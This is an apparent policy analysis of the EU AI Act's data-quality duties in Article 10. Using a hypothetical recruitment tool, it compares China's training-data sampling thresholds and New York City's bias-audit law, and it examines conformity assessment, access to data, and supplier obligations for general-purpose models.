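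The correction fails if the mistakes are related to the decisions, which is quite likely with names. Suppose 9,000 applicants belong to A and 1,000 to B, and the tool shortlists 20% of the 700 members of B with distinctive names and 40% of everyone else. The true rate for B is 26%, which is 14 points below the rate for A. A method based on names finds those 700 and classes everyone else as A, which produces an apparent gap of 20 points. The formula would increase the error by raising the estimated gap to almost 21 points.

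A standard could permit inference if it required providers to measure the accuracy of their guesses on a sample of actual applicants, check whether the mistakes were related to the decisions, and report the gap before and after correction. The sample would need applicants' own answers about their ethnicity, so the provider would still have to rely on consent or Article 4a, but for far fewer than 20,000 people.

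## Rules that set numbers: China and New York City

Two authorities outside the EU have already added numerical measures to open-ended duties on AI. China set pass rates for the training data of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. New York City set a formula for measuring bias in hiring tools, but no pass mark.

### China's duty to improve training data

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 7(4) requires providers to take "effective measures" to improve their training data and increase its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity.

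The Chinese central government's April draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), was stricter because it required providers to "be able to ensure" all four qualities. The EU also softened its wording, but it still requires a result to be achieved as far as possible. China's final text requires only effective steps toward the four qualities, so a provider could arguably comply by making very one-sided data slightly less one-sided.

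The figures come from two technical documents. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published the first, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. The second is a national standard that builds on it, GB/T 45654-2025, which appeared as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) and took effect on 1 November 2025. Both contain the same three limits:

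| Test | What the provider checks | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Data from each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before and after collection | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Inspection by hand | At least 4,000 randomly chosen items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Inspection by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

An item is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, copyright infringement and violations of privacy. Two of the risks, which cover grossly inaccurate or useless content, apply only to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information. The 2025 standard applies both inspections separately to text, images, audio and video, so a provider that uses all four has to inspect at least 16,000 items by hand.

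### What a sample of 4,000 can detect

The data pass the inspection by hand if at most 160 of the 4,000 items fail. The result depends on the true pass rate, which is the share of acceptable items in the whole corpus (the body of training data):

| True pass rate | Expected failures in the sample | Chance that the corpus passes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 0.2% |
| 95.5% | 180 | 7% |
| 96% | 160 | about 50% |
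| 96.5% | 140 | 96% |
| 97% | 120 | over 99.9% |

The test therefore separates a 95% corpus from a 97% corpus almost perfectly, whether the corpus has a million items or a billion. A provider could inspect 4,000 short texts in only a few days, and another inspector who drew a fresh sample would usually reach the same result unless the true rate was very close to 96%.

But a small percentage of a huge corpus is still a lot of data. A corpus of a billion items with a true pass rate of 97% would almost certainly pass, even though it would contain 30 million unacceptable items. The test is also likely to miss rare content. If one item in 100,000 promotes terrorism, a billion items include 10,000 such items, yet a sample of 4,000 has only about a 4% chance of containing even one. Finding one would hardly change the score, because the test gives every risk the same weight.

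TC260 also requires providers to filter out "all" illegal and unhealthy information, so meeting the 96% pass rate does not entitle them to keep the data that fails. Taken literally, this requirement is as impractical as the EU's original demand for data "free of errors". The pass rate gives providers a standard they can meet.

Several details could still decide the result:

- **Sample size for sources.** The 5% limit comes with no minimum sample. If 10% of a website's pages are unacceptable and the provider checks only 20 of them, it will find no more than one bad page, and accept the site, about 39% of the time.
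- **The item.** Neither document defines how long an item of text is. If 1% of pages are unacceptable and the bad pages are scattered at random, 99% of pages pass, but only about 90% of ten-page documents do.
- **The inspector's judgement.** One of the listed risks is harm to the national image. If one inspector rejects 3% of the items and a stricter colleague rejects 5%, the same corpus passes with the first and fails with the second.
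- **The software.** A provider may use lists of forbidden keywords both to filter its data and to test them. If it uses the same list twice, the filter has already removed everything the test could find, and the score will be close to 100% regardless of what remains.

TC260 sets requirements for the keyword list's size, coverage and updating, but does not require a separate list for testing, so the manual inspection is a useful check on the software.

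### Which of the four qualities China tests

The pass rates say little about the four qualities in Article 7(4). The 31 risks fall into five groups, which closely follow the five points of Article 4 of the Interim Measures, on prohibited content, discrimination, commercial ethics, other people's rights, and the reliability of services. The committee put its numbers on unacceptable content, which inspectors can recognise one item at a time. For the four qualities themselves, the 2025 standard offers much less:

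| Quality | Nearest requirement in the 2025 standard | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | No "false and harmful information", one of the 31 risks | None of its own, but failures count towards the 4% |
| Accuracy | Check a sample from each batch of labels made to teach the model a task, and redo the batch if it is inaccurate | None |
| Objectivity | Labelling rules that guide workers towards objective data | None |
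| Diversity | "Multiple" sources for each language and type of data | Two would seem to be enough |

Of truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity, the sampling tests directly cover only truth, and only in part. A text that gives the wrong year for a battle passes because it is false but probably harmless. The accuracy test has no set sample size or tolerance. For objectivity, an assessor checks whether the labelling rules mention it. A provider could meet the diversity requirement with two news sites that publish the same agency reports, although the standard also requires a "reasonable" combination of Chinese and foreign sources if the provider uses foreign data.

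The Chinese rules do not apply to a recruitment tool that only sorts applicants, but trying their test on the 20,000 job applications shows what it can miss. Nearly all of the applications would pass, since few people put illegal content in a CV. An inspector might read 4,000 applications alongside the recruiters' decisions and find nothing discriminatory in any of them, because no single rejection shows that recruiters shortlisted women half as often as men. That pattern can be seen only across the whole dataset, as can the shortage of Portuguese applications.

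### How binding the Chinese figures are

In 2024 the 96% and 98% limits were requirements. The 2025 standard moved them to an appendix "for reference" and kept only the 5% limit on sources in its main text. It is also a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number indicates, but according to its introduction, it supports the procedure providers use to register their services with the authorities.

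Under the 2024 document, providers may assess themselves or hire an outside body, and they submit the report when they register. At least three responsible people must sign a self-assessment. A provider that fails some provisions receives the overall result "partially met" and must explain why. A provider may also depart from a provision if it proves its own method is equally safe, much as the EU would allow departures from common specifications.

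CSET, the Washington research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. But the authorities can check compliance under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, which requires providers to cooperate with inspections and explain the sources and types of their training data and their labelling rules.

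### How New York City turned bias into a ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" of the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

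The law defines a bias audit as an "impartial evaluation" that includes, but is not limited to, a test for disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. It names only the categories that employers already report to the federal government, which are sex and race or ethnicity, and leaves out age, disability and pregnancy.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, then wrote implementing rules that reduced the minimum audit to the selection-rate ratio. This ratio, called the impact ratio in the rules, is each group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.

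The auditor calculates the ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. An employer in New York would have to publish the recruitment tool's ratio of 0.5 for women but could keep using it, because neither the law nor the rules set a minimum ratio.

Auditors may do more than the minimum, but they get little direction. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave them to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

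### The four-fifths rule

American employers already had a threshold for this ratio. Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, under a federal guideline quoted in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The recruitment tool shortlists 35% of men, so to reach a ratio of 0.8 it would have to shortlist at least 28% of women, or 1,680 women instead of 1,050.

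The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal definition of discrimination. A ratio below four-fifths is a reason to investigate further, but a higher ratio does not prove that a tool is lawful.

The threshold works badly for small groups. In the city's own worked example, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, giving the group a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they justify the omission and publish the group's numbers. This avoids meaningless results but removes the smallest minorities from the comparison.

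### What the ratio can miss

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers and 80 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25.

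Pooling can hide differences too. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing the ratio for a single position from the ratio for all positions together. In the city's worked example, a vendor supplies data from several employers and the auditor appears to merge them. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for technical posts, and the same numbers apply for office posts. A tool shortlists 40% of men and 20% of women for the technical posts, and the reverse for the office posts. Each type of post has a ratio of 0.5, but the merged data show a 30% shortlisting rate for both sexes and a perfect ratio of 1.

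The auditor must also report how many people are missing from the calculation because nobody recorded their sex or ethnicity. Gerchick and colleagues found that tools could often breach the four-fifths rule once the possible effect of these gaps was accounted for. For example, a tool that selects 400 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women has a ratio of 0.9. If it also rejects 300 women whose sex was not recorded, the true ratio is 0.69.

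### Few audits and weak enforcement

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how the law worked a few months after enforcement began in July 2023. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and for the notices that tell applicants about a tool. The students had up to 30 minutes for each employer.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
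|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had none at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the labour market may differ.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by posting no audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives an interview slightly more weight than the software's output has no duty to audit the software, even if another employer using the same software does. An employer without a published audit might also use no such tool, be waiting for an auditor, or have put the report where the students did not find it. Outsiders can therefore count the employers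 that comply but not those that don't, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with poor results also had a reason not to publish them, because a year of daily fines would cost at most $547,500 and a discrimination case can cost much more. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had withdrawn a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. Wright and colleagues concede that their data cannot prove selective publication, but the pattern is what one would expect from it.

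Later evidence is consistent with this. Gerchick and colleagues searched for well over a year and found 116 audits published up to early November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. But an industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible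 department. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also records that the review covered July 2023 to June 2025.

The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and better handling of complaints. The law was still in effect in August 2026, and an Illinois law has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January of that year (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

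### What the EU could borrow

China's sampling plan would be the easiest part to reuse. JTC 21 could adapt it to faults an inspector can recognise in a single record, such as a wrong date or a clerk's mistake in a label. The committee would still need its own sample sizes, because inspecting 4,000 of 20,000 applications is a heavy burden for a small provider. It would also have to define the item and the fault more carefully than the Chinese documents do.

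Inspectors cannot, however, judge representativeness from a single record. A committee that wanted a number quickly might, like TC260, set one for something easier to count. The EU has some protection against this, because the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements a standard covers. If a European standard set a pass rate for correct dates, the Commission would have good grounds to refuse to cite it as covering the requirement that data be "sufficiently representative".

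The impact ratio would transfer well for sex, which many employers record. It would be harder to use for ethnicity, because a European provider would first have to satisfy the conditions in Article 4a, whereas New York's categories match those that American employers already report to the federal government. Timing is another obstacle, because New York's audits normally use results from a tool's actual use, but a European provider has to comply before the first sale. The provider could calculate the ratio for the recruiters' past decisions, or run the finished tool on past applications, but it would not yet know how employers will use the scores.

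New York City's problem with scope should be smaller in the EU, where whether a recruitment tool is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. An employer probably could not escape the AI Act by giving the tool's score slightly less weight. But weak enforcement could easily recur, because New York City had an exact formula and its officials still missed most of the problems state auditors found in the same documents.

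JTC 21 could also use the four-fifths rule as American agencies do, as a reason to investigate further rather than a final judgment. An automatic limit of 0.8 would fail the recruiters' decisions even if the types of post explained the whole gap. A standard could instead require every provider to report the ratio both overall and for each type of post, and to give an explanation when the ratio falls below 0.8.

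## What an assessor can check, and who holds the data

New York City requires employers to use an independent auditor, but the AI Act leaves the first check of most high-risk systems to the companies that develop them. The recruitment provider will assess its own tool before the first sale, and nobody outside the company has to look at its 20,000 applications unless an authority later asks to see them.

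### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 determines who assesses an AI system. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system, without a notified body, under the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that it developed the AI system as documented.

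The rule is stricter for biometric systems, such as face recognition. A provider may assess such a system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must assess it. According to a recital in the amending regulation the European Union adopted in July 2026, biometrics is currently the only use in Annex III that involves notified bodies.

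AI in regulated products is assessed under the relevant product law, which may require a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers do without one if they have applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a manufacturer can use that option only if the standards or common specifications it has applied also cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 10.

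If the Commission has still not cited a dataset standard when the rules start to apply, makers of face recognition systems and some medical devices will therefore need an outside assessor. The recruitment provider will still assess itself. It will lack a presumption of conformity, but no outsider will test its reasoning before the system is sold.

Outside assessors may also be new to the work. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices are temporarily allowed to assess the AI in those products if they have shown they are independent and competent. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

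### Who may see the data

The Act gives each party different access:

| Who | When | Access to training, validation and testing data |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Before and after sale | Its own data, plus whatever its suppliers share |
| Notified body | Before sale, where the law requires one | Full access where relevant and necessary, if appropriate by remote connection |
| Market surveillance authority, which polices products on the market | Usually after sale | The same full access, plus the documentation |
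| Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights | Usually after sale | Documentation, through the market surveillance authority |
| Employer using the tool | After purchase | Information in the instructions for use, "when appropriate" |
| Rejected applicant | After the decision | None, but a right to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision |

Annex VII sets out the notified body's rights, and Article 74 sets out the market surveillance authority's. A notified body that is not satisfied with the provider's tests must carry out its own. It can also examine the trained model's parameters, but only if all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

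These powers are strong because they let both bodies count the Portuguese applications themselves, but they only help if the applications still exist. Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the tool goes on the market, but does not mention the datasets. Data protection law limits how long the provider may keep applicants' personal data. If a tool is first sold in 2028 and an authority investigates it in 2031, the provider may still have a careful description of the 20,000 applications but no longer have the applications themselves.

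Article 4a lets a provider use sensitive data, such as the applicants' ethnicity, to test for bias, but the provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias and must not let "other parties" access them before then. The article does not specify whether an assessor counts as another party. Even if assessors are allowed access, one who arrives after the deletion can read the test result but cannot repeat the test.

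### The planned standard on conformity assessment

The Commission's standardisation request also includes a standard on conformity assessment. JTC 21 began work on this standard, prEN 18285, in October 2024. Its public scope, given in DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework*, covers procedures and processes for both internal control and assessment by a notified body. The standard is for providers of high-risk systems that are preparing for or conducting an assessment, but providers of other systems may use it voluntarily.

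StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285)* describes a somewhat different document, written mainly for organisations that develop or run certification schemes. That document would match assessment activities to the phases of a system's life. The intended audience matters because a professional certifier usually knows how to draw a sample or question staff, while a small recruitment company assessing itself for the first time may need step-by-step instructions.

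Neither description mentions how to test a dataset. Under the standardisation request's division of subjects, test methods belong in the dataset standard, and prEN 18285 would cover who checks, when and how. prEN 18285 can build on an earlier technical report, CEN/CLC/TR 17894. According to the scope published by the British standards body, BSI, that report reviewed existing assessment methods and examined whether AI poses particular difficulties, including for assessing data quality.

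A standard on procedure could still make self-assessment more credible. It could require the checker to be someone who did not prepare the data, and specify how the checker draws a sample. Without such rules, a developer could make a cursory check of their own work and call it a conformity assessment.

### Five kinds of evidence

An assessor can combine several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Recruitment example | What it can miss |
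|---|---|---|
| Documents | Read the log of where the applications came from | Anything the provider left out or copied wrongly |
| Interviews | Ask recruiters how they chose whom to shortlist | Habits they do not notice or will not admit |
| Recomputing a measure | Count the Portuguese applications again | Errors in the records themselves |
| A fresh sample | Compare 300 random applications with the original CVs | Rare faults and small groups |
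| Tests of the finished system | Run the tool on new applications | The cause of a fault |

Documents are the easiest evidence to obtain, and internal control relies mostly on them. Interviews can reveal practices that nobody wrote down. For example, a recruiter might explain that once staff had filled a post, they marked everyone else as "rejected", including good candidates whose applications they had not read. The labels would then partly reflect how early people applied.

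Recomputing catches arithmetic mistakes and some false claims, but it doesn't check whether the data are correct. If the provider's file lists 400 applicants as Portuguese, the assessor will also count 400, even if 100 of them entered the wrong country.

With a fresh sample, the assessor can check the data against reality. Suppose the provider reports that 1% of its applications contain an error, and the assessor finds errors in 12 of 300. If the true rate were 1%, the expected number would be three, and the chance of finding 12 or more would be below one in 10,000. The assessor would then have good grounds to reject the provider's figure, after perhaps two or three days of work. However, the assessor must choose the sample and needs the original CVs to compare it with.

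*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts openness about data into two levels. At the first, the developer describes the data and how it acquired them. At the second, the developer gives some access to the data, either by saying whether a particular document is in the dataset or by handing over part or all of the dataset. The paper is mainly about generative AI, but the two levels also fit the recruitment data.

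Even with full access, an assessor can't be sure that the provider handed over the file it used for training. Suppose the provider trained the tool on the original 20,000 applications but gives the assessor a file with 4,500 extra Portuguese ones. The assessor will count 4,900 Portuguese applications out of 24,500, or exactly 20%, and the data will seem to match the target population. The assessor can test for this, because a model usually fits the examples it learned from slightly better than new ones. If the tool fits the extra applications no better than applications it has never seen, the provider probably did not use them in training.

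The reverse deception, leaving out data that the provider did train on, is harder to detect. If the provider omits from the file a further 5,000 applications that it had no right to use, the assessor does not know what to look for. Shen and colleagues consider it very difficult to verify that a developer has disclosed all of its training data.

A standard could make both kinds of substitution riskier by requiring the provider to record a digital fingerprint of the dataset, a short code calculated from the file, when training starts. Changing a single application would change the code, so the assessor would notice if the provider improved the file afterwards. The fingerprint cannot prove that the provider trained on that file.

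### Errors in records of origin

Article 10(2)(b) requires data governance practices that cover the origin of data, and documents are often the only evidence of that origin. In the best-known test of such documents, the Data Provenance Initiative, lawyers and machine learning researchers traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2023 that licence information on popular dataset hosting sites was missing in over 70% of cases, and that error rates exceeded 50%.

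A wrong licence does not in itself breach Article 10, and a provider that collects applications directly from employers has a much shorter chain to document. But the audit shows how easily information about origin gets lost when people copy and combine datasets. A provider could accurately copy a wrong entry from a hosting site into its own records, and an assessor who compared the two would not detect the error.

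To find the mistake, the assessor would have to trace the dataset back to whoever created it, as the Initiative did. That takes too long to do for every source but is feasible for a sample. Some claims can't be checked even this way. Shen and colleagues point out that querying a model can't show whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether a company paid its data workers what it reported. They expect that checks may have to start with complaints from workers, suppliers or consumers who know that a statement is false. An authority that wants to enforce Article 10(2)(b) would therefore need a way to receive such complaints.

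### Choosing the test or the model that passes

Evidence can also mislead when every document is genuine. The 2023 paper *Fairness Hacking* uses that term for two ways to make a system look fairer than it is. One is to test many groups with the same measure and report only the convenient results. The other is to try many measures and report only the one that gives the desired answer. The recruitment provider could easily do the second by publishing its tool's equal precision for men and women and leaving out the selection rates.

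Black, Gillis and Hall described a related danger in *D-hacking* (2024). The name comes from "p-hacking", the practice of trying statistical analyses until one looks significant. A company trains many versions of a model, measures discrimination in each and picks the version with the least. It may do this in good faith, but that version may have scored well partly by chance on the test sample and may discriminate more when used on other people.

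Suppose a standard allows a gap of 5 percentage points between the shortlisting rates of men and women, and every version of the tool shortlists 35% of men and 27% of women, a true gap of 8 points. The provider tests each version on 470 men and 470 women. With samples of this size, the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a single version has a 16% chance of passing. If the provider trains ten versions and tests each on a different sample, the chance that at least one passes is 82%. A version that passed would still have only a 16% chance of passing on a fresh sample. If the provider tests all ten versions on the same sample, their errors partly coincide, which reduces the advantage of testing many versions but usually doesn't remove it.

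Yet training many versions can also help reduce bias. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments in which retrained models had similar accuracy but very different gaps in selection rates. In those cases, picking the version with the smallest gap is a real improvement. The models were trained on small subsets of the data, so the paper presents the results as an illustration of its method, not as typical of industry.

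The same paper estimates an upper limit on the likely gain from another round of training. This could help with the vague duty to take "appropriate measures" against bias. A provider could stop training once the likely gain fell below a level it had fixed in advance, and an assessor could check the calculation, though the estimate doesn't determine what that level should be.

American lenders already search this way, because US law prohibits unjustified disparities in lending. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), many participants said that when a model failed their firm's test, they looked for one that performed about as well with less disparity. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest among those within 1–2% of the best performance. Testing methods varied between firms, and participants partly blamed regulators for providing "no concrete,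 crispy, guidance".

The number of versions a provider tried is therefore a poor sign of misconduct. A better check is whether the provider retested the chosen version on data not used to choose it. A standard could require this final test, set the measure in advance, and have the provider report how many versions and measures it tried. Some of the evidence should already exist, because Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed. But the provider compiles that documentation itself, and unrecorded tests leave little trace.

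### Building on a model from another company

So far the provider has held its own training data. Suppose it now builds a second version of the tool on another company's general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model. That company first trained the model on an enormous collection of text, in a stage called pretraining. The recruitment provider has never seen this text and may not know whether it includes any Portuguese CVs.

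*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) studies such a design with a bank's development and compliance teams. The model extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, turns it into lists of numbers that software can compare, and scores each applicant. The software then ranks the applicants, and a recruiter makes the final decision. Bias from pretraining could enter at any of the first three steps. The model might misread a Portuguese job title, for example, or give a lower score to a CV that mentions a women's sports club.

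Punzi and colleagues turned the Act's requirements into a checklist of questions for developers, and found that the provider may depend on the model's developer for answers. The provider remains responsible for the finished system even without them. The study covers a simplified system and one partner bank, so it can't show how often model developers refuse to help, but any company that builds on a closed model depends on its developer in the same way.

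Adapting the model does not usually make the recruitment provider responsible for the model itself. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Even then, it has to document only its own changes and the new training data. A recruitment company that adapts a large model with 20,000 applications will be far below that limit.

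### Does Article 10 reach the pretraining data?

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that Article 10(2)(b) of the Act, on the origin and original purpose of data, can be read as covering personal data used to train the underlying model, not only data the provider collected to adapt it. The Act's definition of training data supports this broad reading because it covers any examples that set a system's learnable parameters, regardless of who did the training, and pretraining sets nearly all of a language model's parameters.

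Paul and Nandy take the narrower view that an organisation adapting another company's model does not normally control that company's training data and does not owe documentation for them. In their view, it has to rely on the supplier's documents and pass them on. They consider it a mistake to demand that a company further down the chain provide a record of every item in a web-sized collection.

Article 10(6), the exception for systems that involve no training, fits hand-written rules much better than it fits instructions written for an existing model, as in the design that Punzi and colleagues studied. A provider that only writes such instructions could try to invoke the exception because it trains nothing itself. But its system still relies on a trained model, and Article 10(1) covers systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data".

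The definition fits the broad reading better, but applying all of Article 10 to pretraining data leads to odd results. Data must be relevant to the intended purpose, and most web pages have nothing to do with recruitment. If any Portuguese text counted as relevant because the tool has to read Portuguese, hardly anything would be irrelevant. The provider would also have to show that text collected for no particular purpose was sufficiently representative of job applicants. On this reading, few companies could lawfully build a high-risk system on a general-purpose model, although the Act is plainly written on the assumption that they will.

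The narrow reading is equally awkward. A provider that trained its own model on biased text would have to examine the text, but one that bought a model trained on the same text would not, even though applicants would face the same bias in both cases.

A compromise would treat the paragraphs of Article 10 differently. The provider would ask its supplier about the origin of the pretraining data and any known biases, record the answers and test the model for bias. It would apply the requirements on relevance, representativeness, errors and completeness only to data it chose itself, including all its testing data. A provider could comply with this, but Article 10 does not distinguish between data the provider chose and data it did not, so a court might not either.

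The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) cover only which systems are high-risk, so they do not settle the question. The Commission intends to publish separate guidelines on the requirements and on responsibilities along the supply chain. None of these guidelines will be binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

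The draft could nevertheless change who has to comply with Article 10. The Commission would treat a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, as high-risk if the company presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's advertising promoted them. A chatbot maker that advertised its product for sorting CVs could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system and have to comply with Article 10 itself. If it had also trained the model, it would hold the training data.

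### What suppliers have to share

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies components for that system. The 2026 wording expressly covers suppliers of AI models. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even under an open-source licence. It is unclear how such an agreement would work for a model that anyone can download without contacting its developer.

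A company can turn an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to rank applicants. Article 25(2) then requires the original provider to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

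A supplier has to share what the provider needs to comply, so the duty to share depends partly on the disputed reading of Article 10. If Article 10 covers pretraining data, the supplier has to share information about the data's origin. Otherwise, the supplier can argue that the provider does not need it. *Regulating AI Agents* makes much the same point about how much model developers must disclose.

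Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must also give companies that build on their models information including the type and origin of the training data and how they selected and prepared it. They must also publish a summary of the training content, using the Commission's template. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) dates the template to 24 July 2025. Developers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the recruitment provider should have a summary for any such model before its own duties start.

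The template covers the main types of source, the names of large public datasets and the size of the data in broad ranges. For text collected from the web, the developer must list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content, or fewer if it is a small company. The recruitment provider could learn from this that a large job site was among the sources, but not how many CVs the developer took, how many came from women or Portugal, or how many contained errors. The summary can support a record of origin under Article 10(2)(b), but it is almost useless for Article 10(3).

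The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers usually limit what they disclose about their training data, which makes it harder for researchers and auditors to judge how the data affect a model's safety. Developers sometimes withhold this information to protect legitimate business interests, but they may also be concealing the use of unlicensed material. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) predicted that companies building on such models would probably be unable to verify whether the training suited their purpose. Later findings by Punzi and colleagues suggest that this is still a problem.

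Supervision is similarly divided. National authorities supervise an independent company's recruitment tool, but only the Commission supervises the model inside it. A national authority that cannot obtain information about the model may ask the Commission's AI Office to enforce access. If one corporate group develops both the model and the tool, the AI Office generally supervises both. Regulators may therefore find it easier to investigate a large developer's own recruitment tool than a small company's tool built on the same model.

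### Can tests of the finished system replace inspection?

A provider that cannot see the pretraining data can still test the tool on applications that experienced recruiters have judged independently. It could then compare the tool's errors for men, women, Portuguese applicants and Portuguese women. For rejected applicants, these results matter more than the make-up of the pretraining data, since balanced data do not guarantee equal performance.

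Such tests can replace inspection for part of what paragraphs 3 and 4 aim to achieve, namely that the system works for the people and settings it is meant for. They have four main limits:

- They cover only the groups and situations in the test. A tool that works well for office jobs in Lisbon may still fail applicants for seasonal work in the Algarve.
- They do not reveal the cause of a fault. If the tool rejects too many women, the reason could be the pretraining data, the provider's own data or the instructions to the model.
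- They provide little evidence of where the data came from. Shen and colleagues note that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so an assessor who fails to extract a CV has not shown that the CV was absent from the data.
- The model may have seen the test before.

The last problem can inflate the measured accuracy. Suppose the tool judges 80% of new applicants correctly, and the provider tests it on 1,000 old applications. If 200 of them were on the web together with the outcome, and the model memorised those outcomes, it will get all 200 right and 640 of the other 800, for a measured accuracy of 84%. The supplier could help by revealing whether particular documents were in its data, without handing over anything else. The provider could also test the tool on applications that employers received after the supplier stopped collecting data.

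Test results can also go out of date. If the tool accesses the model through the supplier's servers, the supplier may replace the model with a newer version, and the provider would know little about how the tool treats Portuguese applicants until it repeated the tests. A standard could require the provider to retest after every such change and to have a contract that obliges the supplier to announce changes in advance.

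Tests of the finished system are therefore a reasonable substitute for evidence about the effects of pretraining data, and in some ways better evidence. But they cannot show that a provider has met its duties on the data's origin, preparation or assumptions. To show that, the provider needs either the supplier's records or an interpretation of Article 10 that does not require those records.

### A verdict on each duty

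The table assumes that the provider trained the tool on its own data and that the assessor has full access to whatever still exists. "Partly" means a standard could cover some of the duty but would leave a substantial judgement open. Without the supplier's help, an outside assessor could confirm almost nothing in the "Auditable" column for the pretraining data of a closed general-purpose model.

| Duty in Article 10 | Testable | Satisfiable | Auditable | Reason |
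|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) Design choices | Yes | Yes | Yes | A dated record exists or it does not |
| 2(b) Origin and original purpose | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Records may be wrong, and the model cannot confirm them |
| 2(c) Preparation | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Assessors can repeat the steps if the original data survive |
| 2(d) Assumptions | Partly | Yes | Partly | Missing assumptions are hard to spot |
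| 2(e) Quantity and suitability | Partly | Yes | Mostly | There is a formula for testing data but not for training data |
| 2(f) Examination for bias | Partly | Partly | Partly | The choice of measure is open, and sensitive data may be missing or deleted |
| 2(g) Measures against bias | Partly | Yes | Partly | Figures before and after are checkable, "appropriate" is not |
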